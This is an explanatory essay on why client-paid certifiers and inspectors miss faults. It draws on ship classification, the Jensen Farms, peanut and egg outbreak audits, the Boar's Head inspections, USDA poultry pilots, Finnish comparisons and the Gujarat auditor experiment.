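In its defence, the American Bureau of Shipping said that in the 25 years before the Prestige sank, only one other tanker it classed had been lost at sea through structural failure, and that was in a severe typhoon (MarineLink). This apparently good record doesn't show that the ships were sound, because most weak ships never meet seas rough enough to sink them. The Erika had survived rough weather in the Black Sea and the Mediterranean with the same corroded tanks in the months before it sank.

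The travelling inspectors' rechecks come closer to a useful measure, because they covered ships that were still sailing. A fair test would also cover similar ships outside the programme and give inspectors enough time to inspect the insides of tanks. The sinkings suggest that inspectors should also record how long a classification society lets a ship sail with a known fault, and which spaces its surveyors never enter because the rules don't require it.

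## Why did food producers with high audit scores cause outbreaks?

The auditor who inspected the Jensen Farms packing shed in July 2011 wrote on the first page of his report that the farm put nothing in its wash water to kill germs. He took off no points for this and gave the shed 96 per cent. Like the surveyor who saw thinning steel on the Erika less than three weeks before the ship sank, he noticed a problem and did not treat it as serious. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) reports that Democrats on the House committee that investigated the farm's listeria outbreak reminded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the Peanut Corporation of America and Wright County Egg had also had high ratings shortly before their products made people ill.

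### How a supplier gets its score

Food producers usually get a third-party audit because a buyer won't stock their product without one. One of the retailers that bought Jensen Farms' melons gave the farm's distributor, Frontera Produce, a list of about ten auditing firms it would accept. Frontera passed the list to the farm, which hired Primus Labs, and Primus subcontracted the audit to a smaller firm, Bio Food Safety. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) gives this account, drawing on staff interviews with the farmers, the distributor, both auditing firms and federal officials. The retailer's list limited the farm's choice, but about ten firms could still compete for the farm's fee.

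Suppliers often know when the auditor is coming. A Frontera executive visited Jensen Farms shortly before the 2011 audit. The two brothers who owned the farm said she advised them on how to prepare for it. She told the committee's staff that she had focused on paperwork, mainly the format of shipping records.

The auditor then works through a checklist that covers the building, the equipment and the written procedures. Primus gave the client a list of violations, a score out of 100 and a pass or fail. A plant failed if it scored below 80 or had a single "egregious" violation.

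Under this kind of scoring, a dangerous fault can lower a plant's score very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe wash water is worth 15 points out of 1,000. A plant that fails only on the water will score 98.5 per cent. The rule on egregious violations is meant to catch such cases, but it works only if whoever wrote the checklist recognised the danger.

Primus carried out about 15,000 audits a year and, by its own figures, passed 98.7 per cent of them in 2010. With so few failures, buyers learned very little from a pass. If 5 per cent of the plants were dangerous and every plant that failed was one of them, almost 4 per cent of the plants that passed would still be dangerous. The high pass rate doesn't prove that the auditors were lenient, because a supplier whose customers insist on a pass has good reason to fix obvious faults before the visit.

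Buyers could have learned more from the list of violations than from the score, but Frontera's executives could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix anything. The government usually did not learn about violations either. Restaurant Business' *Just how reliable are third party inspections* noted that private inspectors did not have to report problems they found to the government.

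### The peanut company that hid its test results

The Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut products to larger food companies from plants in Blakely, Georgia, and Plainview, Texas. A private firm called AIB audited the company. On 22 December 2008, AIB's auditor e-mailed the manager of the Georgia plant about a coming inspection. "You lucky guy," he began, adding that "we need to get your plant set up". Bart Stupak (2009), who chaired the subcommittee that investigated, said in *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply* that the peanut company had selected and paid AIB, and that this audit ended in a rating of "superior".

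Food Engineering's *Congressional hearings put food processors in the hot seat* (2009) dates AIB's report on the Georgia plant to 27 March 2008, nine months before the e-mail, so the two may concern different visits. AIB also gave the Texas plant a "superior" certificate in the summer of 2008, according to HeraldNet's *Food industry safety inspections challenged* (2009).

AIB's audit of the Georgia plant covered good manufacturing practice, which mostly means hygiene and maintenance. This standard audit cost about $1,000, and AIB also sold a much more thorough one for $20,000 to $30,000. The auditor reported open containers of product and gaps in some beams that needed cleaning and sealing, but did not specifically report microbial contamination.

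In early 2009 federal inspectors reported far worse conditions at the company's plants. They saw mould on the ceiling and walls, rainwater dripping into the processing area, dead mice above a false ceiling, and more rodent droppings than they could count. According to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009), the outbreak had made at least 691 people ill by 19 March, and officials had linked nine deaths to it.

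The company had also hidden evidence. CIDRAP News' *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak* (2009) reported that it received at least a dozen positive salmonella tests in 2007 and 2008, and that the FDA determined it had released products that had tested positive. Martin Kanan, who ran the King Nut Company, testified that the peanut company's president had told him there had been no salmonella problems. An official at a private auditing firm wrote to a colleague in February 2009 that even the FDA "had to really pry" to find the extra results. A private auditor cannot demand records, so it would probably not have seen them. But Stupak complained that none of the three customers at his hearing had ever asked the company to disclose its positive tests.

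Concealment explains why an auditor might not have known about the salmonella, but it is a much weaker explanation for the "superior" rating, because an auditor can see a leaking roof and rodent droppings.

### Nestlé's auditors rejected the same plants

Nestlé USA had sent its own staff to both of the peanut company's plants. In Georgia in 2002, they found rodent droppings in the break room cabinets, live and dead beetles, and no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella. They found similar problems in Texas in 2006, and Nestlé refused to buy from the company.

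Comparing Nestlé's audits with AIB's is the closest thing in the three cases to a backcheck, but the two differed in timing and purpose. Nestlé's auditors came years earlier, stayed a full day and decided whether a plant was fit to supply Nestlé, while AIB's used a general hygiene standard. The plants could also have improved between the audits. However, Stupak pointed out that Nestlé's findings in Georgia in 2002 closely matched what federal investigators saw seven years later. AIB's rating could have been accurate only if the plant had become clean after 2002 and then filthy again within about a year of the audit. It is more likely that AIB's auditor missed or excused conditions that Nestlé's had not.

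The two audits differed in more than who paid for them. Nestlé's auditors reported to the company that had to decide whether to buy the peanuts and would have suffered if it had bought contaminated ones. To isolate the effect of payment, two auditors would have to inspect the same plant with the same checklist, one paid by the supplier and one by the buyer.

Cost does not seem to justify the other customers' failure to do what Nestlé did. Nestlé told the committee that each of its audits cost about $1,800, some $800 more than AIB's. Kellogg had relied on private audits, suppliers' certificates and some testing of its own. At the March 2009 hearing, it estimated that it had already lost between $65 million and $70 million on recalls, according to Food Engineering. Even the lower figure would have paid for about 36,000 audits like Nestlé's. After the outbreak, Kellogg began auditing suppliers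 of high-risk ingredients itself.

Heather Isely, co-owner of the grocery chain Vitamin Cottage, told the committee that small businesses could not afford to audit their own suppliers. They could not learn from Nestlé's audits either, because the committee did not publish them until March 2009. A buyer that pays for its own audit has strong reason to make it a good one but little reason to share the result with competitors. Kellogg's chief executive said he would prefer an FDA inspection that every company could rely on, so that companies did not have to duplicate the work.

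At least one private audit of the Georgia plant did contain a warning. At the March hearing, Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, said that an earlier third-party auditor had found no critical control points. These are the steps where a plant checks that it is controlling a hazard, for example by roasting nuts hot enough to kill bacteria. The executives had bought from the company even though, Waxman said, the audit had shown them that it had no plan to kill salmonella.

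### The egg farm with an award

Wright County Egg produced about 1.4 billion eggs a year on five farms. AIB rated it "superior" and gave it a "recognition of achievement" two months before the outbreak, according to a letter from committee Democrats quoted in Food Poisoning Bulletin's *Congress Finds Third-Party Audits Ignore FDA Guidance*. The Democrats did not give the audit's exact date, length or scope. It is also unclear when they thought the outbreak began. People started falling ill in May 2010, but the company did not recall its eggs until August. If the Democrats counted back from the recall, the outbreak had already started when AIB gave the award.

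By mid-September, 1,608 people had fallen ill and no deaths were known, according to Stupak's opening statement in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Outbreak of Salmonella in Eggs* (2013). In August, FDA inspectors had found live rodents in the hen houses, piles of manure up to eight feet high, and flies too numerous to count. They also found salmonella at the feed mill and in the water used to wash eggs.

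Peter DeCoster, who ran the farms, told the hearing that the weather that winter and spring had been unprecedented and that the local co-operative that removed the manure had fallen behind. He said a door in one of the FDA's photographs had come open almost overnight, but he agreed that the manure behind it had taken longer to build up. An auditor who came a few months earlier might have seen less manure.

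The company's own laboratory results are harder to excuse. Between 2008 and 2010, samples taken in and around the cages tested positive for salmonella 426 times, and 73 of these were potentially the type that caused the outbreak. Michael Burgess, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, pointed out that positive samples may be expected on a farm and do not necessarily mean that the eggs are contaminated. But he also mentioned that in one group of 72 samples, only eight were negative. The award is hard to defend if AIB's auditor saw results like these, and if he did not, the audit missed the best available evidence about the hens.

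A tour of the barns could not have replaced those tests, because the salmonella was inside the eggs. Infected hens had passed it on before the shell formed, so even a clean egg from a tidy barn could have made someone ill. DeCoster thought the most likely source was contaminated meat and bone meal in the feed. An auditor could have found out what the hens ate, but would have needed a laboratory test to know whether it was safe.

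### Jensen Farms changes its washing line

Jensen Farms' melons caused the deadliest of the three outbreaks. CDC's *2011 Outbreak of Listeria Infections Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms* (2012) gives a final count of 147 people ill in 28 states and 33 deaths. Half of those who fell ill were 78 or older, and one woman had a miscarriage.

Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, had audited the packing shed himself on 5 August 2010 and given it 95 per cent. At that time the farm cooled its melons in a hydrocooler with chlorinated water. After the audit, one of the Jensen brothers asked Walzel how they could improve. By the brothers' account, he called the hydrocooler a potential "hotspot" because it reused its water, and he advised them to consider other equipment. After also consulting an equipment broker, they bought a line that another business had used for potatoes and stopped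 using chlorine.

Walzel told the committee's staff that he could not remember whether he had given any advice. If the brothers are right, he suggested replacing one machine, and there is no sign that he recommended the potato line or told them to stop using chlorine. But an FDA official and former auditor said that auditors who give this kind of advice have an inherent conflict of interest. Walzel had also worked for the farm as a consultant. The next year's auditor worked for Walzel's company, so criticising the new line could have meant criticising a change his boss had encouraged. Nothing in the committee's report suggests that this influenced him.

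That auditor, James Dilorio, spent about four hours at the shed on 25 July 2011. He listed three major deficiencies: wooden surfaces on the packing tables, no hot water for washing hands, and doors left open during working hours. He also recorded three minor deficiencies, including misplaced stickers on pest traps, and five other failures to comply, such as missing training records.

Four days later the farm began to ship the melons that made people ill. On 10 September, FDA officials took 39 samples around the shed, and 13 contained listeria. Samples from the fields were all negative. The FDA's *Environmental Assessment* (2011) described water pooling on a floor that was hard to clean, and washing equipment that was still visibly dirty after workers had taken it apart and sanitised it. The farm also put warm melons straight into cold storage, where condensation could form and help the bacteria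 grow.

Even if Dilorio had taken swabs in July, he might have found no listeria, because the farm had installed the equipment that month and had barely used it. But he could have noticed that it was hard to clean even when it was new.

The role of the missing chlorine is less certain. FDA officials told the committee's staff that the untreated water and the new equipment were two probable causes of the contamination, but the agency's published list of the most likely factors includes the equipment and not the water. The officials also believed the farm could probably have prevented the outbreak by following the FDA's existing guidance, something an auditor could easily have checked.

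### Sorting out the causes

The Jensen case mainly shows the effect of a poor standard. Dilorio saw that the water was untreated and wrote it down, but his instructions gave him no reason to deduct points. An auditor paid by the retailer would have given the same score using the same checklist. A longer visit would not have changed the mark for the water either, though it might have given Dilorio time to look inside the washing machinery.

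The audits' narrow scope probably mattered more in the peanut and egg outbreaks. Both companies had positive salmonella tests on file, and auditors who reviewed laboratory results would at least have asked about them. The peanut company's managers might have lied in response. Auditors who took their own samples would not have had to trust the managers, although a few swabs can easily miss bacteria in a large plant.

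There is little evidence on how well the auditors were trained. Robert Stovicek, the president of Primus, one of the country's largest food auditors, said that his firm did not have the expertise to decide which best practices the industry should adopt. But that doesn't show how well the firm trained the people it sent into packing sheds. Dilorio did not list the design of the washing equipment among the deficiencies, perhaps because he didn't know what to look for, ran out of time, or had no question about it on his form.

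The last explanation is the conflict of interest, which members of Congress emphasised most. The cheerful e-mail to the peanut plant and the advice to the Jensens show that auditors were friendly with the businesses they were supposed to judge, but not that any auditor raised a score to keep a client. But the pressure to keep clients may also have affected the choice of checklist. A supplier that needs a pass has no reason to hire the firm with the most demanding audit, so an auditing firm that tightens its standard risks losing customers. Stovicek told the committee that Primus would "be a rogue element" if it tried to hold the industry to higher standards.

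Buyers could have removed that risk by demanding the stricter audit from everyone. The retailer had some control over who audited Jensen Farms through its list, and it could also have told those firms to check that the wash water was treated. So buyers who accepted a weak checklist share some of the blame for it, and changing who pays the auditor would not help much if buyers still wanted only a certificate for their files.

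### "Guidelines are opinions"

The auditors replied that they had done the audit they were hired to do. Stovicek said Primus assessed whether clients met the industry's current baseline standards and was not there to push them towards best practice. Walzel told the committee's staff that Primus's policy allowed auditors to deduct points only for breaking FDA regulations, not for ignoring FDA guidance. "Guidelines are opinions," he said, while "regulations are law". He thought that if the FDA wanted farmers to sanitise cantaloupes, it should have banned the sale of unsanitised melons.

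He had a point, because the FDA had no specific regulations for processing cantaloupes, only guidance, and its guidance on melons was still a draft from July 2009. New Zealand's building inspectors had struggled to reject leaky walls because the code gave them no measurable test for damp. The melon auditors had more detailed advice, but no law required farmers to follow it.

But Walzel's explanation does not fit the rest of the audit. Dilorio recorded misplaced stickers on pest traps and a lack of background checks on staff, although the FDA had no cantaloupe regulations that required either. The checklist must have used another standard for these items, and it could have done the same for wash water. The auditors also rated the shed "superior", and a buyer who saw that word would reasonably have assumed that the farm was doing more than the law required.

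The committee's Democrats asked the FDA for new rules and guidance to deal with audits that ignored the agency's existing guidance and the industry's best practices, according to *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits* (Carvajal, 2012). Republicans backed the staff report but did not sign the Democrats' letter, Food Poisoning Bulletin reported. Congress had already ordered an accreditation scheme, but it covered only auditors of imported food.

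Buyers moved faster. Frontera told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that many large retailers had already begun testing cantaloupes for listeria and salmonella. Primus expected buyers to start requiring auditors to take swabs during their visits, and the FDA confirmed this. Swabs give an auditor evidence that doesn't depend on the supplier's word or on whether a rule is binding. But swabs will detect less if the supplier knows the date of the visit and cleans the plant the day before.

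## Do government food inspectors catch more than private auditors?

The Peanut Corporation of America's Georgia plant shipped contaminated products for two years. Inspectors from the state's agriculture department, working partly under contract to the FDA, visited it at least five times in that period, between February 2007 and October 2008. The company neither chose nor paid these inspectors, yet they found about as little wrong as AIB, its private auditor.

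The state inspector noted uncovered product containers and a leak in February 2007, according to FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* on the next visit, in August. That visit found more uncovered product, a damaged tank lid and a damaged wall that was hard to clean. ABC News' *Timeline of the Salmonella Outbreak* calls the August visit a 13-day examination, but the Georgia Department of Agriculture's form (2007) gives a single inspection date and shows that the inspector took no samples. In October 2008 the state found only mildew and dust in a storeroom and some reused shipping bags. The state tested three samples from the plant for salmonella in 2007 and none in 2008.

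AIB had listed much the same kinds of fault. One of the state inspectors had 310 businesses to monitor, and the plant's employees said they usually knew when a state inspector was coming. But the state inspectors had no clients to lose, so fear of losing a client probably doesn't fully explain AIB's leniency.

Government staff were at Wright County Egg every day but were not allowed into the hen houses. CBS News' *USDA Report Cites Egg Farm for "Bugs" 30 Times* reported that Department of Agriculture (USDA) staff in the packing plant, 50 feet from the hen houses, noted insects 30 times in the three months before the outbreak. The hen houses were the FDA's responsibility, but the FDA had never been to the farm, and Iowa's inspectors stayed away because the USDA was there. The USDA staff were mainly grading eggs, and the FDA said the USDA had never told it about the dirt and mould, according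 to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2010).

The FDA also seems not to have inspected Jensen Farms before its melons made people ill. So public and private inspectors can be compared only in the peanut case, where they did about equally badly.

An inspector general reported in April 2010, according to CBS News, that 56 per cent of registered food facilities had gone at least five years without an FDA inspection. The share inspected each year had fallen from 29 per cent in 2004 to 22 per cent in 2008. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 then generally required the FDA to inspect high-risk American plants at least every three years and others at least every five. In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that the FDA had not met its inspection targets since the 2018 fiscal year.

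### Boar's Head: 161 violations and no shutdown

Meat and poultry plants are inspected far more often. Inspectors from the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), or state inspectors working for it, visit them every day they operate. A plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made the Boar's Head liverwurst that caused a listeria outbreak in 2024. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) reports that 61 people in 19 states fell ill, of whom 60 went to hospital and ten died.

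The inspectors at Jarratt were Virginia state employees with the same training and duties as federal ones. They repeatedly recorded old meat and fat on equipment, broken floors, and condensation dripping onto exposed food. In one case a fan was blowing the condensation onto products. Agri-Pulse reported about 92 violations between January 2022 and August 2023, and Meat+Poultry reported another 69 over the following year. Together, these average roughly one every six days, but it is hard to say how unusual that was without figures for similar plants.

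An inspector has to do more than see a fault. Somebody must also record it, notice that it keeps coming back, and use the available powers to stop it. At Jarratt the company had to clean up after each violation, but nobody treated the violations together as a sign that its sanitation had failed. An in-depth assessment in 2022 warned that the faults it listed could affect food safety if the company did not deal with them. It then concluded, "No follow up visit is necessary," as quoted by the food safety lawyer Bill Marler, in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?*

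FSIS could have stopped production at the Boar's Head plant at any time by suspending inspection, because a plant cannot legally ship meat without it. It did so in late July 2024, after Maryland's health department found listeria in an unopened package of liverwurst. A private auditor can only fail the plant and hope that buyers react. But FSIS acted too late, even though its inspectors did not depend on Boar's Head for business.

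FSIS has since told inspectors to check for specific listeria risks every week and has promised them training in recognising patterns. It is also adding tests for a wider range of listeria species. More testing should help, but when FSIS took 81 samples at Jarratt that July, only one was positive, from a pallet jack that moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. An inspector who took five of those samples at random would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including the positive one.

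### When company staff took over the sorting

The United States has come closest to replacing government food inspectors on the slaughter line. Traditionally, up to four federal inspectors work on each chicken line, each checking as many as 35 birds a minute for disease and contamination and telling plant staff which to remove. In pilot projects that began in the late 1990s, the company's own employees did this sorting. One federal inspector at the end of each poultry line, or one at each of three points on a hog line, still looked at every carcass. This let other inspectors spend more time away from the line, checking hygiene and records.

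The company's sorters work for the plant and issue no certificate, and a federal inspector looks at every carcass after them, so they are not third-party certifiers. They have a more obvious conflict of interest than a private auditor does, but much closer supervision. The pilots therefore tested whether a plant could take over some inspection tasks while federal inspectors remained on site.

FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP)* (2011) compared 20 pilot chicken plants with 64 others of similar output, line speed and location. The percentages of samples that tested positive for salmonella were:

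| Year | Pilot plants | Comparison plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| 2007 | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 2008 | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| 2009 | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| 2010 | 4.7% | 4.0% |

The pilot plants did significantly better on salmonella in the first three years. In the last two they did slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Alfred Almanza, who ran FSIS, later said that salmonella was 20 per cent lower in the pilot plants (Government Executive, *USDA*, 2013). That is roughly true of the five-year average, but the advantage had disappeared by the last two years.

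Almanza also said that faecal contamination appeared about half as often in the pilot plants. FSIS had calculated this rate by dividing violations by checks, and inspectors made the faecal checks four times as often in those plants. When FSIS used a statistical model to adjust violations for the number of checks, it found no significant difference between the two groups. A version of the model that adjusted for production instead favoured the pilot plants.

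The Government Accountability Office was unconvinced. Its report *Food Safety* (2013) pointed out that the pilot plants were not a random sample and that the salmonella samples came from a changing set of plants. FSIS officials could not say how many plants each year's figures covered. FSIS had more than a decade of data on whether the pilot plants met their safety and quality standards, but it used data from only two short periods because the rest was on paper at the plants. It never published an evaluation of the five turkey plants, yet it relied partly on the pilots when it proposed new rules for both chicken and turkey.

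Pilot plants also had to join a separate salmonella control programme, which was voluntary for other plants. The programme could explain some of their early advantage, regardless of who sorted the birds.

### How much could the federal inspectors see?

The chicken evaluation also contains something close to a backcheck on the federal inspectors. In the pilot plants, inspectors working away from the line took about 3.8 million birds off it over two years and examined each for up to a minute. They found visible faeces on about 800 birds per million. The inspectors at the end of the line looked at almost 3 billion birds and recorded faeces on about 9 per million. If both groups recorded everything they saw, the inspectors on the line caught about 1% of the contaminated birds they would have found at their colleagues' rate.

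FSIS presented these figures as evidence that the line inspectors could do their job, but they seem to me better evidence that nobody can do it well at that speed. Ten of the pilot plants ran their lines at between 98 and 162 birds a minute, giving a single inspector around half a second per bird. Inspectors on a traditional line had less than two seconds, and salmonella is invisible at any speed. Taking inspectors off such a line may therefore lose very little, which is much of the case for the pilots.

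The hog results were even less conclusive. FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP) for Market Hogs* (2014) found salmonella in 0.69 per cent of samples from five pilot plants and 1.35 per cent from 21 comparable ones. With so few plants and so little salmonella, chance could easily have produced a difference of that size or hidden a larger one. The rate was much higher, at 3.05 per cent, across all 147 other plants in the survey, but that group was not chosen to match the pilots in size or speed.

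FSIS made a version of the pilot system available to all chicken and turkey plants in 2014 and to hog plants in 2019. The evaluations give no clear sign that the change increased contamination, but they were too weak to show that it was safe or an improvement.

### Inspectors and auditors in the same plants

A Finnish study compares public inspectors with private auditors more directly. *Differences between official inspections and third party audits of food establishments*, by Turku, Lepistö and Lundén, uses 66 official inspection reports and 18 private audit reports from the same ten food plants, all from 2013 to 2015. The official reports were significantly more likely to record faults in five areas: cross-contamination, maintenance, hygienic working methods, sanitation and sampling. The auditors more often found faults in hazard-control plans and recall procedures, but those differences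 could have been due to chance.

Most official inspections were unannounced, while the plants knew when auditors were coming. That alone could explain why inspectors saw more dirt. The two groups also used different standards and came on different days. Turku and colleagues thought the gap was too large for timing alone to explain, and they are probably right, but they could not separate the effects of surprise, training and the auditors' commercial position. Repeated visits to ten plants also provide less independent evidence than 66 separate inspections would.

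The auditors did better at following up, setting a deadline for correcting every fault they recorded. Inspectors set one for only about a quarter of maintenance and sanitation faults and for none of the faults in working methods, though they may have demanded some corrections on the spot without recording them. Even so, an inspector who finds more faults will not necessarily get more of them fixed.

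A later Finnish study, *Comparison of official food control results in Finland between food establishments* (Piira, Kosola and colleagues, 2021), compared how plants with and without a private audit certificate did in government inspections. It covered 1,484 inspections of 59 certified plants and 51 uncertified ones. Inspectors gave one of the top two grades, meaning no risk to food safety, to 98.3 per cent of items in certified plants and 98.0 per cent in the others.

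Certified plants scored significantly better on 15 of the 87 items but worse on two, staff hygiene and general production hygiene. Certified bakeries did clearly better than uncertified ones, while certified slaughterhouses, meat plants and fish plants did not. A private certificate therefore did little to help the Finnish authorities predict what their own inspectors would find. Piira and colleagues advised the authorities not to inspect a plant less often just because it was certified. But even a large difference in safety could be hard to see when inspectors give nearly every item a good grade.

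Official grades are also an imperfect measure of safety. *Disclosed restaurant inspection results on food safety show regional and local differences*, by Lundén, Kosola and colleagues, reports inconsistent grading between inspection offices. Finnish restaurants that had caused outbreaks had inspection results much like those of other restaurants, although institutional caterers with outbreaks had done worse on some inspection items.

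Douglas Powell and colleagues reviewed audits and inspections together in *Audits and inspections are never enough* (2013). They noted that many outbreaks came from producers that had passed both, and that each visit shows only how a plant looked at the time. They wanted companies to build safety into their daily work and check it themselves. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a government choose between its own inspectors and private auditors.

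### Auditors who must report to the FDA

Congress tried to combine private auditors with public rules in the 2011 Act. Under its accredited certification programme, the FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which approve private auditors to certify foreign food producers. The producer still pays for the audit, but audits for certification must be unannounced and check compliance with American food law. An auditor who finds a serious risk to public health must tell the FDA immediately, and an individual auditor cannot return to the same producer within 13 months.

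These rules address several of the weaknesses in the Jensen Farms audit, but few importers have used the programme. Most imported food doesn't need a certificate. The FDA can demand one for particularly risky food, and importers need one to join a voluntary scheme that offers faster entry for a fee. Producers that already pay for the audits their buyers demand have little reason to buy another.

With more participants, the programme could provide a much better comparison than the Finnish or American records do. The FDA could re-inspect a random sample of certified plants and track how quickly each fixed its faults. For now, the best direct evidence that public inspectors catch more comes from ten Finnish plants, and it covers recorded faults rather than illness.

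## How much does being chosen and paid by the client change what a certifier reports?

The Finnish comparison of food inspectors and auditors could not isolate the effect of the auditors' commercial position, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came much closer. Some audit firms there worked both for factories that had chosen and paid them and for factories that researchers had assigned to them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the system with assigned auditors cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though it also changed things other than who chose and paid the auditors.

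Suppose a certifier has found a fault and is deciding whether to report it. If it passes the work anyway, someone may find out, and it could then lose money, other clients or its licence. If it reports the fault, the client may go elsewhere next time. A certifier that cares only about money will report the fault if

dL ≥ sF

Here d is the chance that someone discovers the false pass, and L is what the certifier loses if they do. s is how much reporting the fault raises the chance of losing the client, and F is the value of that client's future fees.

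To take an invented example, let F be £100,000, s be 0.3 and d be 0.01. Reporting the fault costs the certifier £30,000 on average. A discovered false pass must therefore cost it at least £3 million before honesty pays, which is more than many small firms are worth. Reforms can change any of the four terms:

| Reform (invented figures) | Term it changes | Loss needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|
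| None | – | £3 million |
| A limit on years with one client halves its future fees | F falls to £50,000 | £1.5 million |
| An outside body assigns certifiers, and clients can rarely influence it | s falls to 0.03 | £300,000 |
| Backchecks expose one false pass in five | d rises to 0.2 | £150,000 |
| Assignment and backchecks together | s is 0.03 and d is 0.2 | £15,000 |
| Fines, accuracy pay or loss of licence | L rises | Still £3 million, but the certifier has more to lose |

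Paying certifiers from a central fund does little to reduce the pressure to be lenient if clients still choose their certifiers, because a strict certifier can lose the next job. Central payment does stop clients from withholding the fee until they like the report.

The inequality assumes that the certifier has already looked for faults. On a fixed fee, a firm that never enters a ship's tank or opens up a wall saves money and has nothing awkward to report. Backchecks also help here, because they expose careless inspectors as well as dishonest ones.

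An auditor may also be lenient without realising it, which the inequality doesn't account for. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If they are right, ending the auditor's relationship with the client would do more than heavier penalties, which will have little effect on an auditor who doesn't think he is giving a false pass.

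### When reputation is enough

A certifier's reputation protects the public only if strictness brings in business. That can happen when the people who rely on the certificate influence who issues it and soon learn which certifiers are careless. The marine insurers who used the first ship registers lost money when a ship sank, so they had reason to prefer a strict register. In such a market s may even be negative, because honest reports attract more clients than they drive away.

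When clients need a certificate but gain nothing from a strict one, a certifier can profit from a reputation for leniency. Clients can find a lenient certifier by asking around, without making any threats. Duflo and colleagues note that a factory in Gujarat could also make payment depend on the report's contents.

Duflo and colleagues accept that large firms in a concentrated market have better incentives because they have more to lose from a scandal. But they think recent American history shows that these incentives aren't enough without public oversight. Their main example is credit rating. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Differences between clients cannot explain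 the gap, because both agencies rated the same companies.

Some auditors in Gujarat did build a reputation for accuracy. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the more accurate auditors appeared to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and that their clients received fewer of the regulator's costly penalties. The paper suggests that these auditors used their reputation to protect selected clients from scrutiny. That would explain how honest auditors survived in a poor market, but a trusted auditor can also sell that protection to a client who doesn't deserve it.

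### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court foresaw some of the dangers, so an audit firm could keep a client for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

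These safeguards worked poorly because the board distrusted the reports and hardly used them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half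 of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system. The auditors did not know that this might happen, and the results had no effect on their pay. The researchers could therefore compare what auditors reported with what someone else measured under both systems:

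| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings within the legal limit in audits, compared with backchecks | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Extra readings just below the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Dust readings just below the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, in backchecks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 per cent of all readings were within the limits, while the colleges found that about 56 per cent were. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent.

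Ordinary day-to-day changes in pollution would push the auditors' readings up about as often as down. They would not cluster the readings just under the legal limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. Some auditors also seem to have invented readings for plants that were much cleaner than they reported, probably because making up a number cost less than measuring.

For backchecks under the old system, the researchers favoured plants whose auditors also worked under the new one. The sample was therefore not random, but it allowed them to compare the same firm under both systems. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. Because this compares each firm with itself, better firms volunteering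 for the new system cannot explain the difference.

Plants responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants in the new system was lower than at plants in the old one by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings typically vary. Water pollution was lower by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the overall difference shrank to 0.11, although they believed those readings were genuine.

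The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, probably because the board penalised severe violations far more often. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in less than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to face either penalty even if its auditor reported honestly.

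Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. The benefit estimate rests mostly on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does, and they call the numbers far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers tested the reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who faced backchecks but was still chosen by the plant could gain clients by being lenient. If auditors were assigned but paid the old price, their fee would not have covered the cost of taking samples. An auditor who was paid more but not rechecked could simply keep the extra money.

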